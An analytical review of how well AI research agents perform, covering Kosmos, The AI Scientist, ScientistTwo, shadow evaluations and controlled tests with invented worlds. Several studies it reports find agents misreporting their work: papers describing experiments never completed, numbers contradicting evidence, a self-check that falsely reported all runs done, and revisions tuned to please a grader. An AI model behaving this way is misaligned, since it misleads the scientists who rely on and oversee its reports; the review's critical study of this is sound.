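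Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked experts to judge their accuracy. Without seeing the original code or citations, the experts tried to reproduce each data analysis and looked for published support for each claim about the literature. For interpretations, they assumed the reported results were correct and judged only whether the conclusion followed. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the percentages given in the paper.

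| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the low figure matters because interpretations are what a reader wants from a report, and the experts judged them by the easiest standard. Mitchener and colleagues attribute many of the errors to Kosmos confusing statistical significance with scientific value, as OpenScientist did with TMEM175. Some errors were more basic. In one analysis, the agent seems to have mixed up the values for several mice, making a weak correlation look very strong.

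A typical finding in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. If 79.4% of claims are accurate, about five of those 25 are wrong, and the report does not mark which ones.

Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings from Kosmos. Three reproduce results that people had already obtained, and the other four, they say, add something new. In a study of ageing mouse brains, for example, Kosmos proposed that vulnerable neurons lose the enzymes that keep a certain fat on the inside of the cell membrane. When the fat reaches the outside, it prompts immune cells to eat the neuron. The same pattern appeared more weakly in another group's mouse data, and also in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. These checks show that the genes change together, but not that the change kills neurons.

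Kosmos also linked a protein called SOD2 to less scarring of the heart. Its statistical analysis and a human one each identified 32 proteins, 31 of which were the same. But the mechanism it proposed relied on a binding site that does not appear in current databases. Laboratory tests of the idea were still under way when the paper came out. In materials science, Kosmos found that solar cells produced less current when more solvent vapour was present during manufacture, and the researchers who had supplied the data later confirmed this.

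### Did Kosmos do six months of work?

Kosmos became famous for the claim that a single run does about six months of a scientist's work. If true, this would be strong evidence that agents can relieve a shortage of researcher time. Mitchener and colleagues made two estimates using different methods.

The lower one comes from counting the agent's activity. They assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each data analysis, and works 174 hours a month. An average run includes 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, so the sum is approximately

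(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 707 / 174 ≈ 4.1 months.

More than half of this total is reading. No scientist would read 1,500 papers in full to analyse one dataset. A person who read the 150 most relevant ones and did all the same analyses would need about 2.1 months. Under this method, an agent would appear to save more time if it read twice as many useless papers. The calculation measures how much work the agent did, and is a poor guide to how long people would have taken to reach the same findings.

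The six-month figure comes from a survey of seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos. Each group imagined that its laboratory had received the data on 1 January and estimated how much calendar time it would need to produce similar findings without AI. The average answer was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. A separate question covered how many full-time staff would work on the project. Six calendar months can mean six months of one person's work, or much less if that person also teaches and runs other projects. Mitchener and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as six months of the groups' "own research time".

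Nobody timed a group doing the work. The respondents were collaborators on the project and had already seen the findings when they estimated how hard these would have been to reach. In the survey, they first reported how long a similar past claim had taken them, which probably made their guesses more realistic. The agreement between the two estimates is weak support because each could be too high for a different reason.

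Neither estimate subtracts the human work that a run requires. Scientists have to clean and label the data beforehand and check the report afterwards, and Kosmos gave different results when they prepared the data differently. A report with four findings contains about 100 claims. If these divide between types as the 102 statements did, about 54 are data analyses and 27 come from the literature. At Mitchener and colleagues' own rates of two hours per analysis and 15 minutes per literature claim, checking those would take about 115 hours, or two-thirds of a month. That would still leave a large saving if the findings were worth months of work. But the checking needs an expert in the field, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

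### Robots that run the experiments

In all these cases, people did any necessary bench work. A robot scientist such as Adam automates the bench work too, in a cycle that the early review *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* calls closed-loop learning.

Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has since added language models to Adam's successor, Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how the new system studies brewer's yeast. The researchers supplied the yeast's genome, a description of its metabolism and earlier studies. The system then identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and revised its ideas. The paper, published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, reports several new interactions between chemicals in yeast. For instance, glutamate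 made the compound spermine slow the cells' growth more than expected.

Here the agent chose the specific questions, whereas people choose them for most other agents. People had already chosen yeast, though, and built the laboratory around it. Yeast is easy for a robot to work with because it grows fast and biologists know its genes well.

Automation can also greatly increase the number of experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated biology laboratories, reported a project in which GPT-5 designed recipes for making protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds, and the cost of making a test protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best method. People still had to handle reagents and improve the procedures. The task suited robots because each reaction was tiny, quick and gave a simple numerical result.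 A person designing this many experiments by hand would have been the slowest part of the process. However, the cost reduction applies to one protein and one production system, and a study of ageing mice could not run nearly as fast.

The number of compounds an autonomous laboratory reports can overstate what it has discovered. In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported in *Nature* that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. The team used software to determine from X-ray patterns whether each attempt had succeeded. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues, specialists in crystal structure, re-examined the products and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software had fitted the X-ray patterns badly, and that many of the supposed new compounds were known ones whose atoms were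 less neatly arranged than predicted. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better.

### Failure rates and comparisons with people

All these projects report selected examples. Gottweis and colleagues gathered predictions for 34 types of cancer but tested drugs for only one, because testing all of them would have cost too much. Mitchener and colleagues describe seven findings but don't say how many runs produced nothing useful. Roberts and colleagues were more open and listed every question they gave OpenScientist during the test period, explaining how they chose the four they featured. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether a system succeeds once in three attempts or once in a hundred.

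Co-Scientist draws on open-access papers, and scientists rarely publish failed experiments. It may therefore recommend a drug that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned without publishing their results.

In a fair trial, an agent and an unaided team would each propose candidate drugs, and staff in one laboratory would test both sets without knowing who had proposed which. If 20% of the team's candidates worked and 40% of the agent's did, the laboratory would need to test about 80 drugs from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. The liver fibrosis project tested two from one side and three from the other. The organisers would also need to log the hours that people on both sides spent choosing, preparing data and checking, rather than rely on estimates as Mitchener and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues did.

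## Agent-written papers judged by reviewers and experts

No single measurement can establish the value of a research paper, which depends partly on whether the question was worth asking, the comparisons were fair and the conclusions follow from the results. Somebody has to read the paper and judge it. Conference referees, AI graders and experts on a paper's exact question have all graded papers by research agents, and their verdicts differ widely. Most of these papers are about machine learning, where an agent can run every experiment on a computer.

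### The AI Scientist and Zochi at conferences

Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, produces a paper in four phases. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the journal version of the work, describe them as follows:

1. Within a field that a person names, the system builds up a list of ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing papers.
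2. It writes code and runs the experiments. In the more open-ended version, it tries several variants of the code, keeps the best and branches out from there. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and removes components one at a time to see which of them matter.
3. It fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite.
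4. An automated reviewer, also built on a language model, grades the result.

The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference, and this one invited work on the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept. That put it above the average threshold for acceptance, which the other two did not reach. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the negative-result paper, but the team withdrew it, as arranged in advance.

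The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so it would have accepted about two of three ordinary submissions. The team's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and chose the final three papers for their fit with the workshop's topic, correct code and correct formatting. They changed nothing in the papers. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this selection the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. But someone would still have had to find the good ones, and checking that code correctly implements an idea takes skill.

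Yamada and colleagues also report that papers improved with newer models and with more computing power per paper. Both trends are based on grades from the automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, the reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%. This matches the agreement between two human committees at NeurIPS, another leading conference, but the automated reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. This leniency need not distort a comparison between models, so the trends may well be real, but it weakens the finding that papers from recent models come close to the standard for acceptance at a workshop.

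Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The bar for acceptance was much higher than at the workshop. The paper presents a method for getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, say in one place that human involvement was limited to preparing the manuscript, but elsewhere they add internal review and the rebuttal, in which authors answer the referees' criticisms. A good rebuttal can change a referee's mind, so the acceptance may partly reflect people's arguments.

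### How much an acceptance shows

NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of decisions, and that about half of the list of accepted papers changed. Disagreement on 23% of decisions can change half the list because conferences reject most papers. For example, if each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 230, each has accepted 115 papers that the other rejected, which is 46% of its list.

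Acceptance therefore depends on luck for many papers near the threshold. *PaperScorer* (2026) trained models to predict acceptance from a paper's text, and the models did little better than chance on papers with middling ratings. So a single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, and even weaker evidence of the quality of the system that wrote it.

Selective reporting makes this worse. Suppose each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance. A company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰), and can announce it without mentioning the rejections. The first version of The AI Scientist cost $15 a paper, so 20 papers would cost $300. Yamada and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting all three of their submissions and stating they had submitted to no other venue.

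Referees also see little of how an agent reached its results. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden faults in the methods of AI-written papers. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance on a balanced set of cases. With records of the agent's work, the figure rose to 81.5%. The paper also cites a study by Beel and colleagues in which five of 12 experiments failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

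### ScientistTwo and AI graders

AI graders cost little and can read hundreds of papers, which makes it easier to avoid selective reporting. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used them to test a Google Cloud system of the same name on 107 problems, each from a paper accepted by ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML. The system lists the weaknesses of the existing method and proposes ways to overcome them. It tries each idea on part of the data before running the full experiment, and uses successes and failures to develop new ideas. After it drafts a paper, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises the draft, and the system runs further experiments to answer the criticisms.

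ScientistTwo finished 86 papers. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of them, but the system had revised them in response to ScholarPeer's reviews. The better-known acceptance rate of 72.1% comes from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI grader that had no part in the system's development. It accepted 62 of the 86 finished papers, which is 58% of the 107 problems attempted. Nam and colleagues also had this grader assess the human papers from which the problems came. The counts below are whole numbers inferred from the percentages they reported.

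| Conference | Human papers the grader accepted | ScientistTwo papers the grader accepted | Problems ScientistTwo attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 5 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 29 of 38 | 25 of 33 | 38 |
| ICML 2026 (spotlight papers) | 62 of 64 | 34 of 49 | 64 |
| All | 94 of 107 (88%) | 62 of 86 (72%) | 107 |

ScientistTwo's papers matched the human ones from NeurIPS but did much worse than the ICML spotlights, which the conference had selected as especially good. The grader rejected all 46 papers that Nam and colleagues collected from seven earlier systems, including The AI Scientist and Zochi.

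However, all the human papers in this comparison had already passed peer review. Interpreting an AI acceptance also requires knowing how often the grader accepts papers that the conferences rejected. *PaperScorer* found that leading AI models reliably identified only the lowest-rated papers. If the same is true of this grader, the 72.1% shows that most of ScientistTwo's papers avoid obvious weaknesses, not that a human committee would accept them.

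An agent that revises its work to suit a grader may also raise its score without improving the research. On the 49 papers based on ICML problems, one round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 47% to 80%, and the Stanford grader's from 49% to 73%. A second round raised ScholarPeer's to 94%, but the Stanford grader's fell to 69%. The first round seems to have made the papers better, since both graders accepted more of them, but the second helped only with ScholarPeer, which had guided the revision. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites tests in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of deliberately fabricated papers.

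An audit of ScientistTwo's code provides firmer evidence than the grades. In all 49 papers that Nam and colleagues audited, rerunning the code reproduced the claimed scores. Before they added an agent to repair mismatches, the method described in the text differed from the code in 11 of 50 papers. The audit shows that the scores are real, but not that the improvements matter. The median gain over the human method was 7.7%, on problems where people had already chosen the question and how to measure success.

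Agents that choose their own questions have received lower marks. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated five papers by such agents as favourable or borderline for a workshop, below main-conference standard, and low in novelty. Conferences have so far been cautious about AI grades. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a conference that gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review with no score or recommendation to accept or reject.

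### Shadow evaluations by the original authors

In a shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues ran two such tests, both based on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

The Personas question was whether one can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. The TabPFN question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old, before anyone knows the right answers for the new data.

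Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 through a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for specialised processors, web access, and several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. The original limit was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth when the agents' own reviews still recommended rejection. The researchers also patched a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no scientific help.

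The authors of the original papers rejected both results.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa objected that the agent in the Personas paper seemed to have picked its five traits by hand, and that it measured them by counting words typical of each. The measure was partly circular, because the agent had also trained the model on text full of such words.

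The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. This surprised the team's colleagues. Nine of the 11 who answered a survey question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who also thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa found one side result interesting: training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers did not make its behaviour harmful more generally.

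Kirgis and colleagues attribute the poor papers to five kinds of failure:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then dropped them if the test failed.
- They responded to criticism without imagination. Their AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".
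- They did not go back and start again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never made another fundamental change.
- They managed time and money badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

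Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. Sub-agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error.

To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, the team repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex. This agent found and used a dataset with a real shift, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It also ended with a negative result and no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the original authors for this run.

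Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews so others could check the verdicts. The scores are so far below acceptance that a modest bias would not change the verdicts.

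However, the design leaves other explanations open. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The test also did not give a human newcomer to either question the same six days, and the original authors took months. It therefore shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not how they compare with a capable researcher given the same time.

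### Newer models and questions from working scientists

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their tests with newer models. The closest comparison so far is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, mostly at US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and specified what a successful paper had to show. Nine agents received these proposals and criteria, along with the original papers, code and data, and had no time limit. The agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both newer than the models in the shadow evaluations.

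Lee and colleagues turned the conditions into a checklist covering integrity (whether the claims match what the agent did), completeness, and the scientist's own standard for success. None of the 135 papers passed all three parts, and 114 failed integrity. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 described work the agent never completed.

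A paper failed if it missed even one item, and 128 of the 135 papers lacked some required file or record, such as a plan written before the tests. The table therefore also shows how many papers met at least 90% of the items in each part. Each of the three named agents wrote 15 papers.

| Agent | All integrity items | 90% of integrity items | 90% of completeness items | 90% of the scientist's conditions |
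|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Six other agents (90 papers) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Newer models clearly did better. Most of GPT-6 Astra's papers were honest and accurate by this standard, whereas none of the papers by Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, passed every integrity item. But only four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers came close to meeting the scientists' conditions.

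Many of the failures resemble those in the shadow evaluations. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In 34, the agents noticed a shortfall but wrote it up instead of fixing it. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that its experiments were complete, but the program checked them against a schedule that already omitted four, so it reported 41 of 41 runs finished. Longer runs by the same agent did not produce better papers.

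GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, including its own, so its lead could partly reflect a bias toward its own work. As a check, scientists read papers by three of the other agents without knowing which agent had written them. The AI grader agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, but it reproduced only about 35 of their 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact. One scientist's criticism was that the papers did not guide the reader through the findings. An AI grader can therefore be useful when an expert has specified what to look for, but it is a poor substitute for the expert's overall opinion.

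### Do agents lack good ideas or good execution?

Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tried to measure how much of the gap between AI and human papers comes from the ideas and how much from carrying them out. Li compared 912 economics papers, which a University of Zurich project had generated entirely with AI, with 41 human papers from two leading journals. When an AI judge compared the papers head-to-head, the human papers won 83% of the time.

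To grade the ideas, a language model summarized each paper in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the chance that the idea was exceptional. The average estimate was 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI papers. To grade execution, another model scored the full papers on six criteria. Human papers averaged 4.38 out of 5, and AI papers averaged 3.84.

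Li expressed both gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The gap was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution, so the share due to ideas is

2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) ≈ 71%,

which leaves 29% for execution. Li calls this a variance decomposition, but it is only the proportion between two effect sizes. It does not show that better ideas would close 71% of the gap.

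The share attributed to ideas also depends on how precisely ideas and execution are each measured. Li averaged two models' scores for ideas, and notes that this made the effect larger than with either model alone, but used only one grader for execution. The share also depends on which criteria are used. The execution gap was 1.43 for explaining why an effect occurs and 0.08 for checking whether results are robust. The share attributed to ideas would be 61% using only the first criterion and 97% using only the second.

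The tournament results point more towards execution. A paper's execution score had a correlation of 0.40 with its rank, compared with 0.22 for its idea score. If each gap is weighted by the corresponding correlation, the split becomes

(2.23 × 0.22) : (0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 57% : 43%.

This estimate is also rough, and it may exaggerate the role of execution because the same AI model judged the tournament and scored the execution. But it shows that a reasonable change of method can easily shift the result.

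The idea and execution scores also overlap. The summary of each idea includes the paper's strategy for separating cause from coincidence, and that strategy also accounts for 25% of the execution score, so a poor strategy counts against both. In addition, the models that scored the ideas were trained mainly on management publications, and editors had already selected the human papers but not the AI papers.

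Experiments with human researchers suggest that ideas are hard to judge before anyone has tried them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests with models from 2024 and 2025 in which reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than researchers' own. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. Similarly, the agents in the shadow evaluations began with hypotheses that the experts respected but tested them badly. In Lee and colleagues' study, the papers fell short even though scientists supplied the directions.

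Li's finding that AI papers had weaker ideas on average is still plausible, because the gap is large. But the 71% is too fragile to use as an estimate of how much the ideas matter. Many of the agents' worst decisions, such as accepting a weak test or giving up on a good hypothesis too early, also fall between the two categories.

### Which shortage the grades point to

Of the three versions of the claim about researcher time, these results best fit the one in which expert judgement is scarce. Agents in the shadow evaluations left credits and time unspent, which suggests that they needed more than extra working hours to produce good papers. They could write code, run experiments and draft text at little cost, but could not reliably tell which evidence would settle a question or when to change course.

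This is clearer evidence of what agents fail to supply than of what science as a whole lacks. Researchers who spend most of the week coding could still gain a great deal from an agent with poor judgement if they supplied the judgement themselves. ScientistTwo's reproducible gains on problems that people had chosen suggest that such help is already available where success is easy to measure.

Agents seem less able to replace a larger and more varied community of researchers. In Li's sample, 74% of the AI papers, but only 24% of the human papers, used the same basic method, which compares changes over time in a group affected by a policy with changes in an unaffected group. This is partly because the Zurich system is designed to look for policy changes to study, but running it many more times would still mostly produce papers of the same kind.

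Judging the output also took a lot of expert time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology newsletter essay on the shadow evaluations, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. Ordinary use would not require such close study, but a researcher would still need to check on the agents occasionally. Five hours into the Personas run, for instance, a supervisor could have told the agent to keep exploring. None of these studies measured how many such interventions a good paper would need, or how many agents one expert could supervise at once.

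## Controlled tests of separate research skills

When an AI agent writes a weak paper, readers can rarely tell which of its skills failed. The agent may have chosen a poor question, run the wrong experiment or ignored the result. Controlled tests hold most of these steps fixed and measure one or two. The experimenter usually knows the right answer in advance, so scoring takes little expert time. But the tasks are much tidier than real research.

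### Finding the laws of an invented world

A model that states a law of physics correctly may simply remember it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research, therefore built five virtual worlds whose laws differ from those on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five hidden laws. Their agent, Albert, has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours in each world. The work passes between five roles:

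- The Explorer takes some first measurements.
- The Theorist reads the results and proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each.
- The Director picks the hypothesis to test next, or submits a theory if it seems complete.
- The Technician runs the chosen experiment without changing the plan.
- The Chronicler condenses old records when they become too long for the model to read at once.

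Each model attempted each world three times, and only its best attempt counted. AI graders tallied the laws the model had stated correctly, and people checked many of the grades. Scores rose with release date, most sharply in the six months before June 2026.

GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two in the chemistry world but all of them in the causal world. Neither model found more than three laws in any of the other three worlds, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 laws, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most about 16. Some laws were not found by any model.

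The scoring is generous. It counts the best of three attempts, so a model that works out a world completely in one attempt out of three, on average, will have a complete best attempt about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). A scientist studying a real phenomenon would have three conflicting theories and no answer key. Albert also loses no points for false laws, so a theory with three true laws and two invented ones scores the same as one with only the three true laws.

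*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a newer test, penalises wrong theories by scoring only their predictions. It gave nine models 80 simulated systems, such as two populations that compete through food supplies the model cannot see. For each system, the model chooses experiments within a fixed budget and writes equations, and a standard program estimates the numbers in them. The equations must then predict the results of experiments the model never saw, including much longer ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven each solved between 17 and 24.

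Ji and colleagues also checked whether failed attempts had lacked data or good equations. In 448 of 490 failures (91%), the experiments the agent had run were enough to fit the correct equations, although in 180 of these the fit had to start from the correct parameter values. For systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved, they then swapped data between it and the agents that had failed. GPT-6 Astra's equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's experiments, while the failing agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's experiments. More experiments alone would therefore have helped these agents very little.

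Many agents judged a revision by how well it fitted the data they already had. One revision by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash cut an ecological model's error on those data by 76% but raised its error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126. A new term made one population grow without limit under conditions the agent had not explored. In 235 of the 510 attempts with more than one submission, the last set of equations predicted worse than an earlier one.

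*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 22 worlds with altered physics, requiring both good predictions and a good explanation. The strongest models passed about half, and consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

### Mixing an alloy on a budget

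In ARIA's other test, the agent optimizes a simulated material instead of discovering laws. The material's quality depends on 40 settings, and the agent looks for a good combination using as few experiments as possible. The first 15 experiments don't affect the score, but further ones lower it. Each experiment gives noisy readings of four properties, such as hardness and conductivity, but the final score depends on the material's true quality, so submitting the material with the highest reading is risky. If an agent measures 20 equally good materials with a typical error of 5 points, the highest reading will be about 9 points too high on average.

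Rowstron and Chadha ran two OpenAI models and two Google models 50 times in each of four setups. In the simplest, the agent could only use the instruments. The others let it write and run programs, consult a memory of strategies from earlier runs, or do both. A filter removed exact settings from the memory so agents could not copy old answers.

Neither programming nor memory reliably raised the scores. When allowed to program, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The Google models often wrote large search programs that were reasonable in principle but ran out of time or computer memory. GPT-5.4 tended to write short scripts that tried small changes to the best material so far, and when it was also given memory, it used only about 22 experiments.

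Agents can carry outdated advice forward in memory as well as useful advice. Epoch AI had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times while taking notes, and they showed very little sign of learning from one game to the next.

For comparison, Rowstron and Chadha also wrote an ordinary optimiser, a program that searches the 40 settings by a fixed procedure. They built it with a coding tool once they understood the problem. Anyone using an agent that scores below such a program is paying for flexibility the task doesn't need. However, the comparison favours the optimiser because people had already defined the settings, the goal and the cost of an experiment. Agents could have an advantage where the goal or the instruments change during the work. For a fixed search like this one, a researcher may save as much time by using AI once to write the optimiser as by having an agent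 run every experiment.

### Revising beliefs when the evidence changes

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds. To find out what determined success, they first gave the models separate questions about the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. They scored the answers with a formula from educational testing:

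P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ríos-García and colleagues then used these abilities, together with the task and the scaffold, to predict how often an agent would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance in success that their statistical model explained, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning.

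A factor's share of the variance depends on how much that factor varied in the experiment. The three models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions, so the 1.5% does not show that scaffolds matter little in general.

Changing the scaffold can greatly change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals a player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that let it keep notes and 98.6% with OpenAI's own scaffold, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. At the low setting, the change of scaffold raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

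To examine how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of runs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. In 68% of the runs, the agent collected evidence and then ignored it. It never updated a belief in 71%, and it revised one because the evidence contradicted it in only 26%. Even in the tasks that depended most on testing hypotheses, the agent ignored evidence in 60% of runs.

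An agent whose first guess was right had nothing to revise, so the 26% does not mean that agents kept three-quarters of their refuted hypotheses. Ignoring evidence is still a fault, even when the final answer is right. The study compared models and scaffolds with each other, not with chemists doing the same tasks.

Other work suggests that a scaffold designed for belief revision can improve it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that followed a general planning procedure spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. When a scaffold required it to record each hypothesis, test and change of belief, the agent completed the whole cycle from hypothesis to revised belief. *EvoSCM* (2026) reports better explanations and predictions in three domains when an agent kept several competing causal models and revised them after each experiment.

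Newer models have a related problem. They can choose an answer that the data don't support and still be marked correct, so ordinary accuracy scores conceal the problem. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and edited the data behind them. One version removed the evidence for the right answer, and another reversed it to support a different answer. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies a certain cell type. It noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data but chose it anyway, and the benchmark marked the answer as correct.

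The last column of the table counts an answer only if the agent got it right with the original data, changed or qualified it when the evidence was missing, and gave a different answer when the data supported one.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Correct and responsive to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
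| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

Haiku, the least accurate model, was the most responsive, but partly because it often changed its answer without noting that evidence was missing. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology and keep the old answer after a reversal, but most agents that kept it never mentioned a conflict.

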